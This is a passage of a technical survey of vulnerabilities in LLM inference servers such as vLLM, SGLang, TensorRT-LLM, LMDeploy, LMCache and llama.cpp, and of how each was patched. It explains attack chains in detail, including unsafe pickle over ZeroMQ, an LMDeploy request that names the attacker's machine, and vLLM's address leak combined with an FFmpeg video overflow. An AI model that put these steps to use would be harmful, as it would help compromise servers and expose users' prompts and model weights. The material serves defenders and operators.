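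Oligo describes CVE-2025-30165 more broadly, calling it "critical", a label that CVSS reserves for scores of 9 and above, and warning that one vulnerable node could let an attacker run code across the cluster. For vLLM, that warning is true only if the node is the primary machine. An attacker who took over a secondary machine would not gain control of the primary through this channel, because vLLM did not unpickle anything sent back on it. Oligo's general point about clusters still holds. An operator who contains a break-in on one machine may assume that the others are safe, but with this flaw a break-in on the primary gave the attacker control of them all.

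### The same broadcast code in vLLM's newer engine

The maintainers decided not to fix CVE-2025-30165. V0, the older of vLLM's two engines, had been off by default since version 0.8.0. They considered the fix "fairly invasive" and thought few operators used the affected configuration. NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail* describes the decision in the same terms. Oligo Security nevertheless lists the flaw as "fixed" through the switch to a safe V1 engine. The switch protected operators who kept the default, but anyone who turned V0 back on for a multi-machine deployment was still vulnerable. OSV gives 0.10.0 as the first unaffected version.

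The advisory states that V1 is not affected. In an early version of V1's multi-process code, vLLM's developers noted in a comment that it "does not support multi-node setting". The broadcast queue carried pickles, but only between processes on one machine. A later version creates the queue with the address of a primary machine and lets workers on other machines read from it. In vLLM's published source, the queue's receiving function still calls `pickle.loads` on data from the network.

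V1 therefore now has much the same arrangement that the maintainers described as a flaw in V0. In March 2026 an automated reviewer on GitHub flagged this as critical in a comment on a proposed change. Automated reviewers raise many false alarms, but the published source code confirms this one. The practical risk is the same as before, since an attacker still needs control of the primary machine or the network path. For operators who run V1 across several machines, "not affected" in a 2025 advisory does not cover current versions.

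The queue has some protection. The primary binds its socket to one address instead of every interface, and workers on the same machine use shared memory and local sockets that cannot be reached over the network. But the XPUB socket doesn't check who subscribes, so anyone who could reach the port would presumably receive a copy of the messages sent to the workers. That would expose data but would not let them run code.

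### Local or remote access in TensorRT-LLM and Max Serve

For two other projects in Oligo's list, the published scores disagree about whether an attacker could use the flaw over a network.

According to NVIDIA's description of CVE-2025-23254 in GCVE (2025), an attacker needs "local access to the TRTLLM server" to exploit the TensorRT-LLM flaw. NVIDIA scored it 8.8, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-23254* (2025). If the attack worked over a network and NVIDIA's other ratings stayed the same, the CVSS score would be 9.9. Oligo cites a score of 9.3 from NVD, which may be based on an attacker who needs local access but no privileges, since the CVSS formula gives 9.3 in that case.

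Oligo says the sockets in all these engines use TCP, the internet's standard connection protocol. This is consistent with NVIDIA's rating, because a program can bind a TCP socket to the local address 127.0.0.1. A flaw that needs local access still matters on a shared GPU server, where someone with an ordinary account could use it to take over the inference process and read other people's prompts.

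The Max Serve flaw, CVE-2025-60455, affected only servers started with the experimental option `--experimental-enable-kvcache-agent`, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-60455 Detail*. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-60455* (2025) lists a score of 8.4 and local access, while OSV's *GHSA-7xcv-9j6c-2fmc* (2025) lists 9.3 and network access. The two scores are not directly comparable because OSV's uses version 4 of CVSS. Miggo describes an attacker who connects to the ZeroMQ port, which supports the network access listing.

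### What each repair protects against

Meta replaced pickle with JSON in Llama Stack. The patch defines seven kinds of message, such as a task, a result and a cancellation, and lists the fields that each may contain. The receiver reads the bytes as JSON, checks them against these definitions, and ignores requests that don't fit. A message can no longer name a function for Python to call, which removes the route to code execution even if a stranger can reach the socket. But the patch does not add a password or a key, so someone with access to the socket could still send a valid task and use the GPU for free, or cancel another user's request.

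Modular switched to msgpack, according to Oligo. Msgpack is similar to JSON but stores data in a compact binary form, which suits engines that send many messages per second. It has the same strength as JSON and the same gap, which is that it doesn't identify who sent a message. vLLM's V1 engine also uses msgpack between the API server and the engine core, according to *vLLM V1 EngineCore & IPC Architecture*, by a developer writing as hungchun0201. V1 uses pickle, however, to broadcast to the workers. SGLang-Omni, a newer project from SGLang's team, also uses msgpack for its ZeroMQ messages, according to SGLang's *Communication*.

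NVIDIA kept pickle in TensorRT-LLM and added message authentication with HMAC, a way to prove that a message comes from someone who knows a secret key:

1. The processes share a secret key before they exchange any messages.
2. The sender combines the key with the pickled message to compute a short code, and sends the code along with the message.
3. The receiver computes the code again from the bytes it received and its own copy of the key.
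4. If the two codes match, the receiver unpickles the message. If not, it discards the message unread.

The HMAC check has to come before unpickling, because unpickling a malicious message can run the attacker's code. The check lets the receiver reject messages forged or altered by someone without the key. It does not hide the contents or protect against an attacker who has the key. NVIDIA's *Source code for tensorrt_llm.executor.utils* defines an environment variable for the key, so an attacker who can read the environment of that process may be able to forge messages. An attacker who compromises one process in the group can use its key to run code in the others.

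HMAC also protects only the connections where developers enable it. A later change to TensorRT-LLM, described on GitHub, added a random 32-byte key to the messages between the main process and workers started through Ray. In that design, the server checks messages only if it has received a key, so a programmer who forgets to supply one gets an unprotected connection and no error. In May 2026, NVIDIA disclosed another unsafe deserialization flaw, this one in TensorRT-LLM's MPI server, a different channel between processes. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33255* (2026) lists versions before 1.2 as affected.

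vLLM's repair for CVE-2025-47277 changed only the address. vLLM's documentation lists a function that can create a TCPStore around a listening socket that already exists, which is presumably how vLLM forces the store onto the private interface. This keeps out the internet but not an intruder on the private network, who can still send a pickle.

PyZMQ's guide also recommends CurveZMQ, which protects the connection instead of the message by adding encryption and authentication to ZeroMQ itself. Jupyter's *Transport security for kernels* describes how it works in Jupyter, a popular tool for running Python code in notebooks. A client has to present the server's correct public key, and the server drops any other connection before passing data to the program. None of the repairs that Oligo lists used CurveZMQ.

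When Oligo published its account, Sarathi-Serve had no patch and SGLang's patches were incomplete. Neither flaw had a CVE, so a scanner that compares installed versions with lists of CVEs would not have reported them. Researchers found more flaws of this kind in SGLang and other engines in 2026.

### Open ZeroMQ sockets on the internet

Oligo also searched for ZeroMQ sockets reachable from the internet by looking for the recognizable sequence of bytes that a ZeroMQ socket sends at the start of each connection. It reported "thousands" of exposed sockets, some "clearly belonging to production inference servers". It did not publish an exact number, a date or an explanation of how it recognized the inference servers.

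The opening bytes show that a program uses ZeroMQ, but not which program it is. Jupyter also uses ZeroMQ, as does much software unrelated to AI. Even if the program is an inference engine, the socket may carry JSON or msgpack, or it may be a broadcasting socket like vLLM's, which sends pickles but never reads them. To confirm that a socket was vulnerable, Oligo would have had to identify the engine and its version, or send a test message that ran code, which would have been unlawful on other people's servers. The count is best read as an upper limit on the vulnerable ZeroMQ sockets that the search could see, and the true number is probably much lower.

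The search would also have missed some vulnerable servers. PyNcclPipe's socket was not a ZeroMQ socket, so it wouldn't have answered with those bytes, and sockets on private networks don't appear in internet scans. Operators can check their own machines more reliably by listing the ports the engine listens on. In *Vllm sockets usecase (criu, k8s, checkpointing)*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a user posted such a list from a running server. Several of the engine's internal sockets listened on an address reachable only from the same machine, but one listened on every interface.

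Oligo recorded demonstrations of code execution on TensorRT-LLM and Max Serve, but evidence of real attacks is missing. CISA recorded no exploitation of the Mooncake or TensorRT-LLM flaws when it assessed them in the spring of 2025, within about a day of their publication. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) shows that the vLLM broadcast flaw is not on CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited, and puts the estimated chance of an attack in the next 30 days below one percent. Oligo warned that attackers could install cryptocurrency miners and cited the ShadowRay campaign as an example, but that campaign targeted Ray, not the sockets described here.

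## The same unsafe sockets in 2026: SGLang, LMDeploy and LMCache

On November 5, 2025, the same month Oligo published ShadowMQ, SGLang's developers added a new ZeroMQ socket that listened on every network interface and unpickled whatever it received. In 2026, researchers reported more sockets with this flaw in SGLang, LMDeploy, two smaller engines and LMCache, a program that lets engines share a KV cache.

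Many of these sockets came with features that split an engine's work among more processes. One is multimodal generation, in which the engine produces images or video as well as text. Another is disaggregation, which lets operators use separate groups of machines for reading prompts and writing answers. This is useful because reading a prompt takes a lot of computing power, as the GPU processes all the tokens at once, while writing the answer one token at a time depends more on memory speed. The machines must pass KV caches to one another and coordinate when to delete them. Some engines also run the encoder, which turns pictures into numbers the model can use, on separate machines.

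Developers have to write code for each new connection, and pickle is still the easiest choice. Some of SGLang's messages contain PyTorch tensors (arrays of numbers), which pickle handles automatically and msgpack does not support.

### SGLang's March disclosures

Igor Stepansky of Orca Security, a cloud-security company, reported two such sockets to SGLang and CERT/CC on February 4, 2026.

CVE-2026-3059 was in the socket from November. When SGLang's multimodal generation server starts, it also starts a broker that accepts jobs from other programs over ZeroMQ. The broker listened one port above the HTTP port, on 30001 by default. SGLang had a setting for the broker's address, but the code ignored it and always listened on every interface. An attacker who could reach the port could run code by sending a single message.

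CVE-2026-3060 was in the part of SGLang that receives data from a separate encoder. It affected only servers started with the option `--encoder-transfer-backend zmq_to_scheduler`. Orca scored both flaws 9.8 but noted that servers set up only for text don't open either socket.

While checking the report, Christopher Cullen of CERT/CC found CVE-2026-3989 in a script developers use to replay the requests leading up to a crash. The script reads the saved requests with pickle, so an attacker has to plant a file and wait for someone to replay it. Cullen's test file ran its code and then returned a valid, empty list of requests, so the script continued normally. Orca scored this flaw 7.8.

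Cullen also wrote a patch that made the broker listen only on 127.0.0.1 by default and replaced pickle with msgpack. However, the broker still fell back to pickle if a message wasn't valid msgpack, so an attacker could send a pickle anyway. Orca considered the patch an acceptable temporary measure because of the new default address. It also counted more than 20 places in SGLang's code that load pickles.

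SGLang's maintainers did not reply to Orca or CERT/CC. The flaws became public on March 11 and 12, two weeks before the date CERT/CC had set, and there was no official patch. Orca knew of no attacks at that point.

### What version 0.5.10 repaired

CERT/CC revised its note on April 7 to say that SGLang 0.5.10 fixes all three flaws, but the developers' own discussion casts doubt on whether it fixes the two sockets.

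A week after the disclosure, *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989* (zwang86, 2026) proposed a repair for all three. It used SafeUnpickler, SGLang's existing pickle reader with lists of permitted and forbidden functions. The check added 300 to 500 nanoseconds per message, which the reviewers agreed was negligible. But one of them, kpham-sgl, objected that attackers could get around the lists however strict they were, and that extending them would become "a game of cat and mouse". The adapter flaw that CERT/CC published four months later, CVE-2026-15969, was a bypass of this kind.

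The two developers then disagreed about what to use instead. zwang86 preferred msgpack because its messages can't name functions to run. kpham-sgl preferred to sign messages with HMAC, as TensorRT-LLM does, because SGLang could protect its many other pickle connections that way without rewriting the messages. They postponed the decision, and zwang86 removed the changes for both sockets from the proposal. The maintainers merged the rest on March 27, which protects only the replay script, with the same SafeUnpickler.

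A second change could have gone into 0.5.10 before CERT/CC revised its note, but the note links only to the first. Operators running 0.5.10 should therefore not assume that either socket is safe, but they can check which address the broker listens on.

The discussion also shows why the developers weren't in a hurry. ShangmingCai, who helps maintain the encoder code, wrote that operators usually run inference servers on private networks, so the problems were "not as severe as depicted in the CVE". After the merge, Cullen asked in the thread for someone from SGLang to join CERT/CC's coordination platform. The developers were willing to work on the flaws in public, but CERT/CC had no contact who could arrange a fix before publication.

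### Three more flaws in May

The security company Antiproof reported three more flaws to SGLang on March 10. It had also found the broker flaw independently, a day before Orca published it. CERT/CC contacted the maintainers on April 2, got no answer, and published *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) on May 18, again with no patch available.

CVE-2026-7301 is in the multimodal scheduler, which receives jobs through a ROUTER socket and unpickles them. zwang86's first draft included a fix for the scheduler's pickle call and listed it under the broker's CVE, but that fix was among the changes removed before the merge.

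CERT/CC states that the scheduler listens on 0.0.0.0 by default. Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang* says the code defaults to 127.0.0.1, but reports that every serving example in SGLang's installation guide sets `--host` to 0.0.0.0. That option also sets the scheduler's address, so an operator who follows the guide to let users reach the server also exposes the scheduler's socket, which users don't need.

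CVE-2026-7302 is a path traversal flaw like the one in TorchServe's handling of archives, and it doesn't involve pickle. Users can upload pictures and videos for the model to edit, and SGLang used the uploaded file's name to decide where to save it, without checking the name for `../`. To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs access to the HTTP API of a server with multimodal generation turned on.

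CVE-2026-7304 is in an SGLang feature that accepts code from users. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every candidate a score, called a logit. SGLang lets a request include a function that adjusts these scores, for example to limit how long the model reasons. The function arrives as text encoding an object made with dill, a Python library that extends pickle to more kinds of function, and SGLang loads it unchecked. If the operator started the server with `--enable-custom-logit-processor`, anyone who can send a generation request can run code this way. The option is off by default, but according to Antiproof, SGLang's documentation recommends it for two popular model families, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.

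CVE-2026-7304 appears not to require multimodal generation, although CERT/CC's note says all three flaws do. Antiproof found the flaw in versions from 0.4.1.post7 onward, and the multimodal code first appeared in 0.5.5. An operator who served only text and relied on the note could have overlooked the flaw.

Restricting the internal sockets would not help here, because the request comes in through the inference API. Switching to JSON or msgpack would not be enough either, as long as the server runs user-supplied functions. SGLang could offer a fixed set of functions, or accept custom ones only from trusted callers.

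### Where SGLang's patches stand

On July 16, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported another unsafe socket (CVE-2026-14890). Some large models consist partly of "experts", smaller networks of which only a few process each token, and operators spread these over many GPUs. SGLang's backup system for the experts opened a PULL socket on an external address and unpickled the messages it received.

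According to the same note, SGLang's developers had begun to replace pickle with msgpack, but the setting `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC` still defaulted to true, so a default installation kept using pickle. CERT/CC advised operators to change the setting to false in the source code.

| Flaw | Vulnerable part | What has to be in use | Published patch status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-3059 | Broker socket | Multimodal generation | CERT/CC lists 0.5.10, but the linked change leaves it out |
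| CVE-2026-3060 | Encoder data socket | ZeroMQ transfer from a separate encoder | CERT/CC lists 0.5.10, but the linked change leaves it out |
| CVE-2026-3989 | Replay script | The script, with a file from an attacker | 0.5.10 restricts what the file can call |
| CVE-2026-7301 | Scheduler socket | Multimodal generation and a reachable host address | No fixed version listed |
| CVE-2026-7302 | File uploads | Multimodal generation | No fixed version listed |
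| CVE-2026-7304 | Functions sent by users | Custom logit processors | No fixed version listed |
| CVE-2026-14890 | Expert backup socket | Expert-parallel backup | No fixed version listed |

The version ranges in vulnerability databases don't show whether newer releases are safe. GitLab lists the upload flaw up to 0.5.12 with no solution available, Snyk lists the scheduler flaw for 0.5.13, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) gives 0.5.14 as the last affected version for the backup socket. These limits probably reflect the newest release when each record was written. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026), an October entry, describes a different critical flaw in versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22, which lets a remote attacker run Python code through a filter that SGLang evaluates as code. Upgrading to 0.5.22 would therefore not have made a server safe, even if that release had closed every socket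 in the table.

### LMDeploy and the address in the request

LMDeploy's flaw, CVE-2026-76850, was in its code for disaggregated serving. After one engine has copied a KV cache from another, it sends that engine a short message to free the memory. LMDeploy read these messages from a socket that didn't listen for connections, using `recv_pyobj()`, the PyZMQ function behind several ShadowMQ flaws.

The receiving engine connects outward to its partner. In vLLM's broadcast flaw, this direction had kept outsiders from simply sending a message to the vulnerable machines. LMDeploy lost that protection because it took the partner's address from an HTTP request. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* explains the flaw, which an attacker could use as follows:

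1. The attacker sets up a ZeroMQ socket on a machine of their own.
2. They send requests to two of LMDeploy's HTTP addresses, `/distserve/p2p_initialize` and `/distserve/p2p_connect`, and name their own machine as the partner engine.
3. LMDeploy connects to that machine and waits for messages.
4. The attacker sends a malicious pickle, which runs code in the engine process. LMDeploy does check that it has received the right type of message, but only after unpickling it.

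The HTTP addresses required no login unless the operator had set API keys, and none were set by default. Servers without disaggregated serving were not vulnerable, because they never started the loop that reads these messages.

A researcher using the name AAtomical reported the unsafe call on July 29, 2026. According to *CVE-2026-76850*, a guide for operators, a later review corrected the report's account of which socket an attacker could use. The engine's listening port only sends messages, so the danger was in the outgoing connection, and a firewall that blocked incoming traffic to the ZeroMQ port would not have helped. The guide adds that encrypting and authenticating the ZeroMQ connection alone would not have been enough, because LMDeploy would have authenticated to whichever machine the request named.

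LMDeploy's developers replaced pickle with JSON in version 0.16.0, released on August 19, three weeks after the report. Every earlier version back to 0.9.2 has the flaw. The engine now checks each message against a fixed definition and skips any that don't match. Operators who can't upgrade can set API keys, which also protect the two HTTP addresses.

### LMCache's route from msgpack back to pickle

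LMCache stores KV caches outside the engine so that vLLM and similar servers can reuse earlier computation. It can run inside a single vLLM process, where it opens no port for cache requests. In multiprocess mode, it runs as a separate server, and the engines' worker processes connect to it through a ZeroMQ ROUTER socket, normally on port 5555.

The messages on this socket used msgpack, the format that CERT/CC and others recommend in place of pickle. But msgpack has extension types, which let a program define its own kinds of data. Each extension has a number and a block of bytes, and the receiving program decides how to read the bytes. LMCache used one extension for objects that msgpack doesn't support, and read its bytes with pickle.

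An attacker could therefore put a malicious pickle inside a valid msgpack message. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains that LMCache unpacked the pickle while reading the message's arguments, before it checked the message's type. A code reviewer could easily have seen msgpack on the socket and concluded that it was safe.

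By default, the server listened only on the local machine. To share a cache among several machines, an operator had to choose another address. LMCache's own example for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, set the server to listen on every network interface. The official container images also ran LMCache as root, so an attacker would have had full control inside the container.

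The security company JFrog disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-105192, on October 7, 2026, before there was a fix. It affected every release from 0.3.9, then a year old, to 0.5.5, the newest stable version, as well as the test versions of 0.5.6. JFrog scored it 9.8 for servers with a reachable address and advised operators to keep the port on the local machine or a trusted network. LMCache's maintainers had not published an advisory.

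The advisory followed on October 16, and version 0.5.6 fixed the flaw. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), the new version no longer uses pickle on this socket and accepts only a fixed list of data types. The example deployments now listen on the local machine, and the containers run without root. Because the message format changed, operators probably have to update the cache server at the same time as the workers that connect to it.

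OffSeq doesn't list a login requirement among the changes, so a machine that can reach the port may still be able to send valid requests to the cache, even though it can no longer run code through pickle. The day before JFrog's disclosure, a GitHub user filed six other reports about LMCache, some alleging that anyone could read other customers' cached data. The maintainers had not confirmed any of the six when The Hacker News covered them.

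### KTransformers and LightLLM

KTransformers, another engine for language models, had a socket much like the one in SGLang's scheduler. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-26210* describes a ROUTER socket that, in `balance_serve` mode, listened on every network interface and unpickled the messages it received. In April 2026, *Fix unsafe pickle deserialization in gRPC PolicyServer (CVE-2026-26210)* (Chocapikk, 2026) proposed binding the socket to a local address and signing messages with HMAC. Three months later, OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) listed what looks like the same problem in versions up to 0.6.3, with a fix in the development code.

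LightLLM used WebSockets, a web protocol for long-lived connections, instead of ZeroMQ. CVE Reports' *CVE-2026-26220* (2026) traces LightLLM's flaw to pickle messages sent between the machines that process prompts and those that generate answers. The engine also blocked listening on localhost, which would have been the simplest protection. In September, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) recorded another deserialization flaw in LightLLM.

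### llama.cpp: an open worker port without pickle

llama.cpp is an engine written in C and C++ that many people use to run models on their own computers. Its optional RPC server (for "remote procedure call") lets one machine hand calculations to others. The server listens on port 50052, has no login and doesn't use pickle. A message can only ask for operations that the server already knows, such as copying a tensor.

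An attacker could still use the llama.cpp flaw to run code. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the server normally checked that a copy would fit in its destination, but skipped the check if the destination tensor had zero elements. The attacker could ask the server where its buffers were in memory, then make it copy data to an address of their choice. As in the Triton chain, the leaked addresses made the memory error much more useful to the attacker.

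VulnCheck disclosed this flaw, CVE-2026-137567, on November 26, 2026, two days after the developers released a fix in build b12658. It affects builds b11450 to b12657, but only on machines that run the RPC server. Faisal reports a severity score of 9.8 and no known attacks or public exploit. The project's documentation had already described the feature as "fragile and insecure" and warned operators never to run it on an open network.

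Tenable's *CVE-2026-34159* describes an earlier, very similar flaw in the same server, which skipped all its bounds checks if a tensor's buffer field was 0. This let a stranger read and write the process's memory. The developers fixed that case in build b8492. Each patch closed one gap in the checks, but the port still accepted requests from anyone who could connect. If the server had verified the sender before reading the rest of the message, a stranger could not have reached either bug.

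Missing authentication can expose a model even without a memory error. One of the SGLang flaws that CERT/CC published on July 30, CVE-2026-15978, lets a remote caller copy all the model's weights if the operator has set no API keys. The attacker uses one SGLang call to set up a transfer between machines and another to start it. Switching to JSON or msgpack would not prevent this, because both requests are valid.

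## Attacks through ordinary requests to vLLM: videos, tensors and tool calls

Operators can hide an internal socket behind a firewall, but they have to leave the inference API open to the model's users. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found flaws in vLLM that an attacker could exploit through that API alone. Some were in vLLM's own code, and others were in the libraries it uses to read pictures and video.

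### A broken image reveals an address

CVE-2026-22778, made public on February 2, 2026, lets an attacker take over a server by sending it a broken image and then a malicious video. It affects vLLM 0.8.3 and later versions before 0.14.1, but only on servers whose model accepts video.

vLLM opens pictures with Pillow, the standard Python image library, also known as PIL. If a user sends bytes that aren't a picture, Pillow raises an error. The text of that error includes Python's default description of the object holding the bytes, and the description contains the object's address in memory. vLLM returned this text to the user unchanged. Triton's error message had given away the name of a private memory region in much the same way.

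According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), which reproduces the maintainers' advisory, the leaked address helps an attacker locate libc, the standard C library, which contains a function for running operating-system commands. The address lies about 10.33 gigabytes before libc. Address randomization normally leaves about 4 billion possible positions for libc, but one error message containing the address reduces them to about eight.

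A wrong guess usually crashes the process, so an attacker would have no realistic chance against 4 billion possibilities. With only eight, the attacker can keep trying if the server restarts by itself, as many operators arrange. Each restart moves everything to new addresses, so the attacker has to send another broken image before guessing again, with the same one-in-eight chance. Over eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (7/8)⁸, or about 66 percent. An operator who watches for crashes might notice the failures. The advisory doesn't explain how the researchers arrived at eight, and the figure probably varies between installations.

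### A video overflows a buffer

The attacker then sends a request with a link to a video:

1. vLLM downloads the file and passes it to OpenCV, a library for processing images and video.
2. OpenCV decodes it with its own bundled copy of FFmpeg, a large collection of audio and video decoders. Each frame of the attacker's video is a JPEG 2000 image, so FFmpeg uses its JPEG 2000 decoder.
3. The decoder copies a large block of brightness data into a smaller buffer meant for color, and the data runs past the end.
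4. The excess overwrites a nearby structure that contains the address of the function FFmpeg calls to release a buffer. The attacker's data replaces it with the address of the command function in libc.
5. When FFmpeg tries to release the buffer, it runs the attacker's command.

The overflow is possible because video formats often store color at a lower resolution than brightness. The brightness plane, called Y, has one byte for each pixel of a picture W pixels wide and H pixels high. The two color planes, U and V, have half the width and half the height, so each needs only a quarter as many bytes. A JPEG 2000 file can include a table that assigns its channels to planes. The attacker's table assigns the brightness data to the U plane, and FFmpeg followed the table without checking that the data would fit. The excess is therefore:

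W × H − (W/2 × H/2) = 0.75 × W × H bytes

For a picture of 150 by 64 pixels, the decoder writes 9,600 bytes into a 2,400-byte buffer, so 7,200 bytes land outside it. The excess grows with the picture's area, so the attacker can choose how far beyond the buffer the decoder writes.

The formula is a simplification. For a picture of 64 by 32 pixels, it gives an overflow of 1,536 bytes, but Wiz's *CVE-2025-9951*, a summary of Google's advisory on the FFmpeg flaw, gives 1,024. The buffer sizes in that example suggest that FFmpeg had padded the rows of the color plane, which made the overflow smaller.

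The data beyond the buffer also depends on the software build and on what the program had already stored in memory, so an exploit that works on one installation may only crash another. But many operators run the same official container image, so an attacker could tune an exploit on their own copy first.

### vLLM's error and the one it inherited

NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* describes the address leak as vLLM's flaw and the overflow as something an attacker can combine with it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* also says the attack depends on the FFmpeg flaw, which has its own identifier.

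| | Leaked address | Heap overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2026-22778 | CVE-2025-9951 |
| Where the mistake was | vLLM's error replies | FFmpeg's JPEG 2000 decoder |
| Effect without the other flaw | Reveals one address | Crash, or code execution if the attacker can find the right address |
| Change in vLLM 0.14.1 | Removes addresses from error text | Moves to a fixed version of OpenCV |

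The 9.8 score for CVE-2026-22778 is for the whole attack. When the same leak later reappeared elsewhere in vLLM, the researcher who reported it scored it 5.3. The overflow alone scores 7.2 under CVSS version 4.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) shows that the FFmpeg flaw had been public since September 9, 2025, and affected every version before 8.0. vLLM's users got a fixed decoder only in early 2026. Updating FFmpeg through the operating system would not have fixed this sooner, because OpenCV carried its own copy from the 5.1 series. The operating system updates also didn't cover every release. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) lists a fix for release 24.04 but none for 22.04 and two older releases, where the change was "too intrusive", and Debian's *CVE-2025-9951* lists its 5.1 package as vulnerable.

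OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* matches vLLM's two code changes to the two flaws. Either change alone would have broken the published attack. But an attacker could still have crashed the server with a video if the developers had only cleaned the error messages, and could have used the leak with the next memory flaw if they had only replaced the decoder.

The "millions" in OX Security's headline has little support. The company cites more than 3 million downloads of vLLM per month, but one organization can download a package many times, and most of those copies may never serve a video model.

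### Why an API key may not stop the attack

vLLM requires no password by default, so on a standard installation anyone who can reach the API can send both requests. According to the advisory, setting an API key may not prevent the attack either. The chat endpoint checks the key, but a second route, called invocations, accepts the same kind of video request and processes it before any authentication.

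An attacker could also have bypassed the key on the chat endpoint itself through a flaw that NVD records as CVE-2026-48746, which affected every version vulnerable to the video attack. The video flaw's "no privileges required" rating is therefore accurate even for servers with a key.

A separate gateway that checks credentials and forwards only the chat route would have blocked attackers without credentials, but not a paying customer or someone using a customer's stolen key. Red Hat lists no workaround that meets its standards for practicality. OX Security suggests disabling video models until the operator can update, which works but leaves users without those models.

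### The leak returns

vLLM's developers added the function that removes addresses from error text on January 9, 2026, and applied it to the code for OpenAI-style requests. Six days later they merged a second interface, for requests in the format of Anthropic's API, which again put raw error text into its replies. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026) traces the same omission to an endpoint for counting tokens, added in March, and to live speech recognition, added in May. A malformed image sent through the Anthropic interface revealed an address just as before.

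vLLM did have a general error handler that cleaned messages, but it ran only for errors that no other code had caught. The new HTTP endpoints caught their own errors and wrote their own replies, and the speech connection didn't pass through that handler at all. Kai Aizen, who reported the problem, suggested cleaning all outgoing error text in one place, so that developers adding an endpoint wouldn't have to remember to do it. NVD gives the first fixed version as 0.23.1rc0, a test release. Even then the error messages revealed too much. Until version 0.26.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-73555* (2026), a rejected request could disclose file paths and usernames from the server.

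Replacing one decoder doesn't remove the risk from inherited code either. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-RXSADDFE · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* describes another FFmpeg memory flaw, found by its AI model Claude Mythos Preview. The decoder for GoToMeeting recordings reads four bytes past the end of a buffer. In October 2026, vuln.today's *Vllm*, a running list of vLLM's CVEs, added a memory flaw that attackers could reach through vLLM. When an uploaded sound file failed normal decoding, vLLM tried again with FFmpeg, and a malformed file could then corrupt the heap. The known effect is a crash, and the fix is in version 0.29.0.

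### Numbers in place of a prompt

A language model converts each token into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Some applications compute the embeddings themselves and send them instead of text. vLLM accepts these prompt embeddings as a tensor saved in PyTorch's format. It loads the tensor in a restricted mode that blocks the usual pickle attack, in which a file makes Python call a function chosen by the attacker. This restriction doesn't stop attacks that exploit CVE-2025-62164, because they require only numbers in the tensor.

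The flaw involves sparse tensors, which save space by leaving out zeros. A sparse tensor contains its overall size, its nonzero values, and the position of each value. To use it, vLLM converts it into an ordinary, dense tensor. PyTorch reserves memory for the stated size and copies each value to its position. If the stated size is ten but one value's position is 5,000, and nothing checks for the mismatch, PyTorch writes that value far beyond the memory it reserved.

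PyTorch can check the positions, but the check is off by default for speed, and vLLM had not turned it on. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026), Omri Fainaro and Bary Levy of the AXION Security Research Team found the flaw. It affects vLLM versions 0.10.2 and 0.11.0.

That range may be too narrow. The advisory attributes the flaw to a change in PyTorch 2.8.0, which vLLM adopted in 0.10.2. A later vLLM advisory says the check has been missing since about PyTorch 2.0. If the later advisory is right, older versions of vLLM that accepted prompt embeddings could also be vulnerable.

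The advisory warns of a crash and "potentially" of code execution, which fairly describes what the researchers had established. The flaw gives an attacker more precise control than the video overflow because the attacker picks both the value and its position, whereas the video overflow overwrites everything after a buffer. An attacker would still need to know what to overwrite, but both affected versions also returned memory addresses in their image errors. Nobody has publicly combined this flaw with the address leak.

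The flaw's score of 8.8 is based on the attacker having an account. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* instead describes the API as unauthenticated, which matches vLLM's default settings. If no account were needed and the other ratings stayed the same, the score would be 9.8.

The developers needed three releases to repair the flaw.

| Version | What changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11.1 | Prompt embeddings off by default | No check for operators who turned them on |
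| 0.13.0 | A check on the positions in sparse tensors | From 0.20.2rc0, a way around the check |
| 0.26.0 | That way around the check closed | |

In January 2026, the maintainers acknowledged in OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) that their first fix was "not sufficient". The remaining problem did not get its own CVE until June, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026). During those five months, a scanner that relied on CVEs could have reported versions 0.11.1 and 0.12.0 as fixed, even on servers that accepted embeddings.

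Attackers could bypass the 0.13.0 check through a race condition, a bug that appears only when two operations overlap. PyTorch's check is a single switch for the whole process. The loading code records the switch's setting, turns it on, converts the tensor and then restores the old setting. OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) explains that a chat request could include several embeddings, which vLLM converted at the same time. If one finished while another was still loading, it could turn the check off before PyTorch had converted the second tensor. An attacker needed only one such request and some luck with timing. OSV scores this flaw 6.3 and lists only a limited effect on availability.

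### Text that the model writes

A model calls a tool by writing the tool's name and arguments as text, which vLLM then parses into structured data. Each model family has its own tool-call format, so vLLM has many parsers, and the operator picks the one that fits the model. CVE-2025-9141 was in one of these parsers.

The parser for Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's family of programming models, had to work out whether an argument such as `5` was a number or text. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-9141*, the parser first tried to convert the argument to one of the standard types, then tried to read it as JSON, and if both failed, passed it to Python's `eval()` function, which runs text as Python code and returns the result. This would correctly convert a list written in Python's notation, but it would also run a command.

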